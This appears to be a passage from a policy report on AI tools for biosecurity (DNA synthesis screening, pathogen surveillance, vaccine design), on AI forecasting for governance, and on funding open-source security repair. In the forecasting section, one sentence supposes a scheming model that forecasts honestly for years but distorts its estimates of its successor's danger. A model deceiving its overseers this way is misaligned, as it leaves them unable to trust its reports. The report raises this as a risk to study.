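| United Kingdom | Guidance, published in October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | None |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Under the proposal, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of annual global revenue |

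To become certified in the United States, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers and report flagged orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

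王 (2026) relays the reactions of three American biosecurity experts in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for synthesizers cover only new machines, although many older ones are in use. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. About 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap, and NTI wants them merged into a law that covers every supplier.

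Britain may also make screening compulsory. In July 2026 the government planned to decide within a year whether to put its guidance into law. In August, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported that the government was considering a law that might require laboratories to screen customers and orders.

Voluntary screening leaves out suppliers that choose not to take part. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Suppliers that do screen have drawn up their own lists of threats, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer turned away by one might therefore succeed at another.

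If 80 percent of suppliers used software that catches 97 percent of dangerous orders, a buyer who placed such an order with a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 78 percent chance of being caught. Perfect software would raise that only to 80 percent, and a buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen could avoid screening entirely. Better AI therefore adds little until more suppliers use the screening software that already exists.

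In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from easily finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. The current policy will achieve less, since it doesn't apply to private buyers.

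### Finding a pathogen nobody was looking for

Most medical tests look for particular pathogens. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports, for example, that Britain's health security agency can collect sewage at 31 sites and has tested it for 12 priority pathogens. Those tests could not detect any other pathogen.

Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without requiring a target chosen in advance. Software sets aside the human DNA and compares the rest with known organisms. A new virus often shares enough of its sequence with known relatives for the software to identify its family. Sequences that match no known organism can also be a warning if they turn up in more samples each week. A sewage sample covers thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor, but it dilutes whatever they carry. Sampling sick patients gives a much stronger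 signal but covers far fewer people.

Britain is building a system of the second kind. Eighteen National Health Service sites are setting up metagenomic testing for patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis in the project takes an average of seven hours, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospitals also send data to a national platform, which received about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026. It detected microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90 percent of them.

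The seven hours are a small part of the likely delay in detecting a new pathogen. Suppose a new virus causes one in 1,000 of the illnesses that these hospitals sample. At 900 samples every six months, finding the first case would take nearly seven months on average, and the chance of finding one during a six-month winter season would be about 59 percent. Ten times as many samples would make it almost certain. A growing epidemic would shorten the wait, but by then more people would be infected. Adding hospitals would therefore help much more than using a faster or more capable model.

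The cost of this system therefore matters, but it is hard to separate from the rest of Britain's spending. The government's pandemic strategy provides around £1 billion for health protection, and that money also has to pay for vaccines, treatments and the ability to test the whole population.

Narrow AI tools already interpret some of the results. The health security agency uses them to examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which bird flu strains might infect people. Staff still have to take the samples, run the sequencers, confirm any surprising results and decide whether to warn the public.

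Combining sequences with other information is a broader task. Fourteen government departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, which combines official data with public sources, and the government relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. A general model could plausibly help with this work, but there seems to be no evidence yet that one detects new pathogens earlier than specialized software does.

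### Designing vaccines and antibodies

An antibody is a protein that attaches to a specific target, such as part of a virus, and can stop the virus from infecting cells. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that its specialized model, Chai-2, had designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. In laboratory tests, at least one design attached to its target for half of the targets, and the work took under two weeks. This is impressive for a narrow model, but a useful drug has to do much more than attach to its target.

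A general model has done some of the planning for such work. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (*Nature*, 2025), Swanson and colleagues had a team of language-model agents play scientists with different specialties. With broad guidance from a human researcher, the agents planned how to design nanobodies, which are small antibodies, against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. They chose to combine three specialized programs, including a version of AlphaFold. Of the 92 nanobodies they designed, two attached better to a recent variant and still attached strongly to the original virus's spike protein. These were also laboratory results, far short of a treatment.

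The general model did work that human scientists would otherwise have done, while the specialized programs evaluated the molecules. Swanson and colleagues did not compare the general model with scientists using the same programs, so their result doesn't show that the model planned better. But it suggests that general models will be more useful for directing narrow ones than for replacing them.

In 2026, the UK government said a University of Cambridge team had developed "the first entirely AI-designed vaccine". The team wants it to protect against whole families of viruses, starting with coronaviruses, even after they mutate, but only trials in people can show whether it does.

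Designing a vaccine took little time in the last pandemic. In January 2020, Moderna finalized the sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months later, after Moderna had tested it on tens of thousands of people. A model that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of that time. AI could save much more by designing a broadly protective vaccine that companies test before an outbreak, or by reducing the number of candidates that fail. Factories matter too, and Moderna has opened one in Britain that can make mRNA vaccines at scale.

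General models will soon be tested on a larger scale in this field. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces a nonprofit that will use them to detect threats earlier and speed up countermeasures. The British government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing and access to their models. Google DeepMind and the company Basecamp Research also plan to offer specialized biological models. The lab was set up in the expectation that general models will help, but it has not yet produced evidence that they do.

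### The same models in an attacker's hands

Narrow AI systems aren't necessarily safe, because a protein model doesn't need to be general to help a malicious expert. Transformer adds that AI has so far progressed unevenly, so the first society-wide harm may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in all others.

One response is to limit access. When Horvitz brought the 2023 results to a workshop, a White House biosecurity official advised him against distributing the paper, according to The Tech. OpenAI will likewise give the AI Biosecurity Lab "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Such limits can work while a company runs a model on its own computers, but they are nearly useless once anyone can download it, because nobody can recall the copies. Caps on computation wouldn't help much either, since a model like AlphaFold takes so little computation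 to train. Aguirre would have to rely on his stricter rules for dangerous subjects.

The other reply relies on the chokepoint. However good a design is, an attacker still has to turn it into physical material, and a supplier can refuse to make it. Defenders can also get a head start by using a new design model to test their screening software before the model is released. The *Science* study shows that the software can be updated, but somebody has to do it each time.

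Gronvall warns that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Her argument is persuasive because those defenses also work against natural outbreaks and don't depend on how someone made the pathogen. But they take longer to put in place. Defenders must show that a vaccine is safe, a step attackers don't face, so AI that speeds up design equally for both sides could favor attackers until the defenses are ready.

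### Comparing narrow and general models

NIST could use the tests it already has to run to settle whether specialized software can screen orders as well as a general model. It could give both the same mix of orders and count the threats each one missed and the harmless orders each one flagged.

Health agencies could test surveillance systems on stored samples from the months before known outbreaks. Each system would receive the samples in date order, and the agencies would record when it first detected the outbreak and how many false alarms it raised before then. The general model would need to have finished training before the outbreak, because otherwise its training data might include what happened.

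The AI Biosecurity Lab could run the test for countermeasures, since it will have access to both kinds of model. Two teams of scientists would work on the same common virus with equal laboratory budgets. One team would use only narrow models, and the other could also use a general agent. If both had a candidate ready for human trials at about the same time, narrow tools would be enough for the design work, and a cap like Aguirre's would do little to slow countermeasure development. If the general agent saved months by planning experiments and preparing paperwork, that would support bounded use of existing general models. If it saved months by designing better molecules, that would be the first good evidence that biological design itself benefits from generality.

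## Forecasting and analysis tools for AI governance

Nearly all the tools in AI governance are general models used within set limits, because the field's questions are too broad for a model trained on one kind of data, such as a protein model. The most developed are forecasters, which estimate how likely an event is, while people take any resulting action.

### How an AI forecaster works

Suppose an agency wants to know whether the United States will tighten its AI chip export rules before July. A forecasting system breaks this into smaller questions, such as whether officials have drafted a new rule, and searches for recent news on each. A language model reads the results and estimates a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems, prompts its own test models to first write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario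 for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

Estimates can vary between runs, so the system usually makes several and combines them. If five runs give 55, 65, 70, 75 and 90 percent, it might take the median, 70. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) instead has a supervisor model reconcile the separate runs.

The last step corrects the system's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often events happen. If events it rated at 70 percent have happened 80 percent of the time, it should raise a new estimate of 70 percent to about 80 percent. Platt scaling, a common method, does this by fitting a smooth curve to past forecasts and outcomes.

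The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80 percent can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain.

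### AI and expert forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half of its questions concern data series such as stock prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters.

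The human data in this comparison are old and rather limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that 39 superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and that their score is based on 57 market questions and 521 data questions. AI systems answered different questions later, and the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August 2026 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent earns 50.

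Every forecaster also saw a market price for those questions, and one who copied it would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, but that price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair.

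Metaculus's tournaments compare AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters, who answer the same questions at nearly the same time and can read each other's comments. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the AI team's score is 100 × ln(AI forecast / human forecast), so zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03. If the professionals had given the true answer a probability of 50 percent, that score would correspond to about 41 percent from the AI team. In spring 2026, the average over 99 shared questions was −1.25, which corresponds to 49.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better.

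*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest tournament, again not a significant difference. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in the spring, but only four did in the summer. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and the AI systems had 90 minutes. AI is now about as accurate as expert teams on short-term public questions, and much faster.

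### Specialized systems and general models alone

Metaculus's best entry in the spring tournament, a general model with one search service and one prompt, came 18th of 173. A similar entry had won in early 2025. The systems that overtook it searched more widely and combined more sources, which suggests that the software around a model now matters more. But newer models may explain part of the gap, since the Metaculus entry ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best-placed developers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models used alone are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

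Almost all of these specialized systems send their questions to a general model, so they are not narrow models. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one exception. Its system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro for most questions, but for one of the databases behind ForecastBench's data questions it uses no language model and predicts from the most similar past cases. A narrow method can apparently be good enough when there are plenty of comparable past numbers, but a question about chip exports has no such series to draw on.

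### Tests that give away the answer

Developers often test a forecaster on past questions, because waiting for new ones to resolve is slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how this can leak the answers. One test set contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by then only if the answer was yes, so a system could get it right without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in that set and at least 10 percent in another had this flaw.

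Search engines also leak information about later events, even when the developer excludes pages published after the test date. An article on how the Electoral College works, published before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, may rank highly only because of that attack. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid these problems by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, so their results deserve more weight than most claims of superhuman forecasting.

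### The questions that governance raises

The spring questions were about things like Tesla's deliveries and the price of gasoline, and all of them resolved by May 2026. Someone deciding whether to halt AI development needs answers about events that have never happened, may be decades away, and are hard to define.

A forecaster's track record is weak evidence of how well they predict rare disasters. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. Ten years would pass without one 82 percent of the time, and in that case a forecaster who said zero every year would score better than one who correctly said 2 percent. Sempere also notes that his own group of forecasters expected much more change from AI than another group chosen for its skill. Short-term results may not settle such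 disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. This gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks.

Forecasters seem to be weak at predicting AI progress itself. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are famous open questions in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. One such surprise would prove little, but Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. The Metaculus prompt advises expecting little change, which works well for most subjects but badly for AI progress. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked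 Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a similar pattern in about a million human forecasts, which were accurate overall but biased in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasts are also hard to score when the outcome is vague. People could disagree about the answer to "Will AI companies take safety seriously?", so an analyst might instead ask whether five companies will publish safety plans by 2028. That can be checked, but the answer would be yes even if all five plans lacked substance.

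When a model forecasts AI developments, its honesty matters too. A scheming model could forecast gasoline prices honestly for years and distort only its estimates of how dangerous its successor would be.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that thieves will steal a company's model within a year. The company responds by improving its security, and nobody steals the model. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A forecast of 5 percent would have scored better, even though the 30 percent forecast may have prevented the theft. A forecast can also help cause the failure it predicts. If a trusted system gives a 60 percent chance that one country will cheat on a treaty, the other may cheat first, and the agreement would then collapse.

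Training a model on the accuracy of published forecasts would reward self-fulfilling predictions, which could make them more common. Developers can avoid this by training only on forecasts that nobody acted on. Officials can also ask what would happen under each course of action, for example how likely a theft is with current security and with better security.

### Comparing policies

Such conditional forecasts would be more useful to a government than ordinary ones, but AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander wrote. Experts he spoke to thought the best systems were still behind top superforecasters.

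Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Countries that license AI developers might have more accidents than countries that don't, because accidents persuaded them to require licenses. To isolate the effect of licensing, a system could estimate the odds of an accident for every combination of other relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. At least one company does something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The institute plans to test the idea in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

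### Evidence, disagreements and monitoring

Other tools would help people use what they already know. Forethought suggests one that checks each new finding against an organization's knowledge base and flags conclusions that may need revision. For example, a regulator that had assumed AI would keep improving at its 2024 pace should reconsider every deadline based on that assumption after METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

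A tool could also find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two advisers put the chance of a serious AI accident at 9.5 and 45.5 percent. Both say the chance is 50 percent if companies fully automate AI research by 2028 and 5 percent if they don't, but the first thinks automation has a 10 percent chance and the second 90 percent. They disagree only about automation, so evidence about automation would help more than another debate about accidents. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study to find where experts disagree about AI speeding up its own development, but people did the work.

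A tool for monitoring an agreement could compare satellite images, electricity use and chip sales to find data centers that break the rules, but it would produce many false alarms. If 5 of 1,000 data centers were cheating, and the tool flagged 90 percent of cheaters and 5 percent of honest sites, it would flag about 54 sites, of which only four or five would be guilty. This would greatly help inspectors, who could visit 54 sites instead of 1,000, but sanctions should not be automatic because most flagged sites would be innocent. The agreement would still have to give inspectors the right to enter.

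### Use by governments and companies

No published case seems to show a government or an AI company changing a decision about AI because of a forecast made by an AI system. Such decisions are often private, and AI forecasters became good only in 2026, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that the tools are useless. Still, their value to AI governance has yet to be shown.

The nearest examples are more modest. Good Judgment uses AI to write questions and reports for clients, with people involved throughout, and says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in a small sample of client work. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell conditional forecasts. Britain's Biothreats Radar serves a government, but it covers disease, not AI. Alexander thinks politicians are hard to persuade and expects AI safety funders to be the first to use AI forecasts.

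### Whether judgment or will is missing

Some people think better judgment should come before the other strategic safety needs because it helps with all of them. A government that misjudges how soon AI will help amateurs make viruses may pay for screening too late, and a company with good alignment research may still release a dangerous model if it misjudges the model's safety. AI forecasts are also cheap now, whereas a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few officials could consult one about every decision.

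The objection is that decision makers often know enough already but don't want to act. OpenAI's managers knew without a forecast that they had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of the company's computing power. Businesses that leave security updates uninstalled for weeks have usually heard that this is dangerous. Aguirre likewise says that his plan mainly lacks political will, not knowledge.

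Political will can depend on information, however. Suppose two countries would both rather pause than race, but each will race if it thinks the other has more than a 20 percent chance of cheating. If both put that chance at 40 percent when it is really 10, a forecaster they both trusted could persuade them to pause without changing what either wants. The same forecaster would not sway a country that prefers to race even when its rival pauses. Better judgment is therefore most valuable where people want the same outcome but distrust each other, and much less valuable where the person deciding profits from the risk.

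### A trial on real decisions

An agency that makes many similar decisions could find out which is missing. For example, officials who license chip exports would record for each application how likely they think the buyer is to pass the chips on illegally, what they plan to decide, and what probability would change that decision. They would then see an AI forecast for a random half of the applications before making their final decisions. Inspectors would later trace the chips from both halves.

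If officials in a trial of chip-diversion forecasts changed their decisions after seeing them, and fewer chips were diverted, the officials had lacked information. Better forecasts would not have helped if the officials ignored accurate ones that crossed their own thresholds for action. Nobody can run such a trial on a decision as rare as halting AI development, but a company could publish in advance the probability of serious harm at which it would delay a release, and name an outside forecaster to estimate it. Others could then check whether the company kept its commitment the first time an estimate exceeded that threshold.

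## Who pays for defensive tools and who adopts them

AI forecasts are now cheap and fairly accurate, but hardly any government seems to use them for decisions about AI. Defensive tools in other fields also go unfunded or unused, often because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay.

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free software library, and a thorough security review of it would cost $50,000. If the review saved each company $20 on average, it would be worth $200,000 in total. But no company would spend $50,000 to save $20, and each would benefit just as much if somebody else paid. Early pandemic warnings have the same funding problem on a larger scale, since a city that sequences its sewage helps protect people all over the world who will never contribute to the cost.

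### Tools with buyers and tools without

A bank will pay to protect its own network because it bears much of the loss from a break-in. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI cofounder Zaremba notes that many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems. He wants the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, to concentrate on organizations that cannot afford to.

Open-source repair has far fewer buyers, because anyone can use a repair for free. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning that coding tools are creating more review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding. The curl project accidentally tested demand when it stopped accepting vulnerability reports during July 2026 but promised to keep serving customers with paid support contracts. No new customer signed up, according to curl's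 *What the bliss taught us* (2026), which concludes that commercial users were not worried. They may also have expected to get any repair for free in August.

Alignment theory has even less of a market. A proof that one training method is safer than another would help every developer, including the competitors of whoever paid for it. Biological data can have the same problem. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to fund them.

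Some companies are turning open-source repair into a product. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes Lightwell, a $5 billion project that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May to protect Red Hat's business customers. Selling repairs brings in money that donations probably never would, but it also gives companies a reason to serve paying customers first.

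### Who has promised what

| Program | Date | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Math Fund | December 2024 | $9.2 million at launch | Grants |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million at launch | Grants |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–2025 | $30.5 million | Prizes |
| Extra DARPA prizes for use in critical infrastructure | August 2025 | $1.4 million | Prizes, paid on proof of use |
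| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | June 2026 | Over $130 million | Grants being finalized |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidized tools, training and support |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | October 2026 | £100 million, plus up to £200 million from companies | Public money, plus credits and model access |

The AI for Math Fund, from Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets, pays for tools and datasets that help mathematicians use AI. The Alignment Project funds outside researchers.

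DARPA gave most of its money to teams whose systems did well in a contest. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* reports that seven semifinalists received $2 million each. DARPA then awarded the top three finalists $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Sabin's *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reports that teams receive an extra $1.4 million in steps, only as they show that operators of critical infrastructure actually use their tools. There seems to be no public record of any payment of this money so far. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* explains that ARPA-H, the federal health research agency and DARPA's partner, also committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the tools into use.

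The OpenAI Foundation's largest figures are hard to interpret because they combine defensive work with other causes. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, but that sum also covers curing diseases, jobs and community programs. Its $25 billion commitment covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, with no published division between them, and AI resilience includes research on how AI affects young people. The $130 million in grants is therefore a better guide to how much defensive work will receive soon.

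Much of the other funding comes as product access and support instead of cash. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI's $1 billion consists of subsidized access to its own security tools, training and technical support, at first for American water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' share of the lab's funding is credits and model access. Recipients cannot use these to pay a hospital technician or buy a DNA sequencer. This support also steers defenders toward bounded use of general models, whether or not a narrow model would do the job better.

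The cash in the table plus ARIA's £59 million program comes to roughly $400 million at $1.30 to the pound. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced that they planned to invest $500 billion over four years in Stargate, a data center project. That averages about $340 million a day, so $400 million would cover little more than one day. The comparison is rough because the table is incomplete and the data centers will also serve customers, including defenders. Defense also may not need vastly more money, since a proof checker costs far less than a data center.

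### From a prize to a working tool

The contest rules required every team that accepted prize money to publish its system. Anyone could therefore download Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, but few people could run it. More than six months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams." Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud and was built for a contest environment that no longer existed. Only four teams had released a local version of their system or instructions for running it locally. Users also could not easily combine one team's bug finder with another's repair tool, because each team had built its system as a single unit.

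Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built a common framework, OSS-CRS. A user gives it a program to examine and a file listing which systems to run and how much computing power and money each may use. Without a spending limit, a system can cost over $1,000 an hour to run. The framework accepts any of the more than 1,000 projects that already work with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. After moving Atlantis to the framework, the researchers found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects.

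The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, set up a special interest group where the former competitors compare their work. OpenSSF also took over hosting OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, another system from the contest. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that by spring 2026 FuzzingBrain had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine of the 25.

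Of the 62 flaws FuzzingBrain reported, 58 percent were repaired, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's 5,000 by November, though a team with fewer reports can give each one far more attention. But in all of Woeste's examples, the people who built a system also ran it. The examples show that the systems work on real software, but not that maintainers or hospitals have adopted them.

Even free tools need people to check their results. Before anyone told maintainers about the real flaws found during the contest, a security firm reproduced 27 candidates by hand, and some turned out not to be security problems under the projects' own rules. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a manual review of 630 AI-written patches that found 20 to 40 percent were wrong even though they had passed every automated check.

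The teams also had to learn how to approach maintainers. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Diecks says some projects found it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself with a patch. The group now suggests first explaining the flaw and how the team found it, then attaching a patch for the maintainers to consider.

### Maintainers take a break

In June 2026, curl (2026) announced that it would ignore all vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, after about four months of heavy pressure. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed neglected features, improved the documentation and went on vacation. No emergency occurred, and they expect to take another break.

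The OpenJS Foundation, home of Node.js and other JavaScript projects, also paused the team that assigns official catalog numbers to vulnerabilities in its projects, from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript world. The team had published 146 vulnerabilities by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. September was its busiest month so far, even though it stopped work on the 17th. The foundation has scheduled a second break from December 18 to January 4.

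Neither pause clearly hurt anyone. If most reports can safely wait a month, AI findings are less urgent than their number suggests, and so is the need for special funding. But one month without visible harm is weak evidence that waiting is safe, because attackers may use a flaw long before anyone notices. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays an argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which would make waiting more dangerous.

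### Why hospitals take so long

Hospitals are slow to install existing patches. In CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, says that patching a vulnerability in health care can take an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. An ARPA-H official gives the same average in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Neither article explains how the average was measured, so the gap between industries is more informative than the exact number.

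O'Neill says this is because hospitals run day and night, cannot simply restart their systems, and depend on old, specialized devices. A better bug finder would not change these conditions. If writing the patch took two weeks of the 491 days, a tool that wrote it instantly would still leave 477 days. Hospitals probably need spare equipment, technicians, and suppliers willing to approve updates quickly. A general agent might help plan the work, but someone would still have to take a scanner out of use to update it.

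### More staff or cheaper models

On one reading of this evidence, money and staff would close the gap, since a few maintainers' salaries are small compared with the value of the software that depends on their work. In September the OpenJS Foundation launched an industry-backed program to pay for bug bounties, report coordination, and support for maintainers. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of about two dozen companies that share the work of merging duplicate reports and preparing patches. By June Athena had turned more than 20,000 findings into over 2,000 patches for 500 projects.

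The other reading is that general models will make repair so cheap that nobody needs a special fund, and there is some evidence for this too. The OpenJS Foundation reports that Node.js cut its security release process from 36 steps to seven and introduced a language model to help classify reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, which spared maintainers from sorting through the rest.

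But these savings have to keep up with a growing workload. Poireault reports that messages to the OpenSSL team's security inbox rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. If AI halved the time each message took, the team would still have nearly four times as much work as before. Cheaper models would reduce the total cost only if the cost of handling each report fell faster than the number of reports grew. That could happen once the tools have found most of the old flaws, but nobody knows when that will be.

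For open-source software, the best use of money now is probably to pay experienced maintainers and the people who check reports for them. Even with cheaper models, pathogen surveillance would still need money for sampling and staff, and alignment theory would still need money for researchers who choose the questions and test the answers.

### Tools that are out of date on arrival

Another objection to funding specialized tools is that general models will overtake them before anyone adopts them. ARIA canceled its specialized AI project partly for this reason. The contest systems seem to fit this pattern too. Chin and colleagues published their framework seven months after the final, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a month later.

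The objection is strong against paying to train a specialist model that will take years to reach users, but weaker against the contest systems, because they already use general models. OSS-CRS sends every request through a program that can choose between language models, so a better model can improve the system instead of replacing it. The parts that test patches, limit spending and remove duplicate findings will still be useful with a better model, though instructions written to compensate for an older model's weaknesses probably won't be.

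Funders can reduce the risk by paying for common interfaces and trained staff, which, like good datasets, remain useful after a particular model is replaced. They could also reserve more of each prize for adoption. DARPA's $1.4 million for putting its contest systems to use in critical infrastructure equaled less than 5 percent of its main prize fund, although the systems turned out to need months of further work before outsiders could use them.

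### Paying at random

A funder could compare paying for staff with subsidizing access to AI models by randomly dividing 300 widely used open-source projects into three equal groups. Each project in the first group would get a paid part-time maintainer. Each project in the second would get free use of the best general model and a service that filters reports. The third group would get nothing until the trial ended. After a year, independent reviewers would count the correct repairs each project had released and the hours its maintainers had worked, and estimate how many users had installed the repairs.

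If the paid maintainers released many more patches for the same money, funders should hire people. If the projects with free models did equally well at a much lower cost, special funding would be needed mainly to get the tools into use, and perhaps not for long. If installation was slow in all three groups, the money should go to the organizations that use the software. Hospitals could find where their delays arise by recording when each patch became available, when the device's supplier approved it and when staff installed it.
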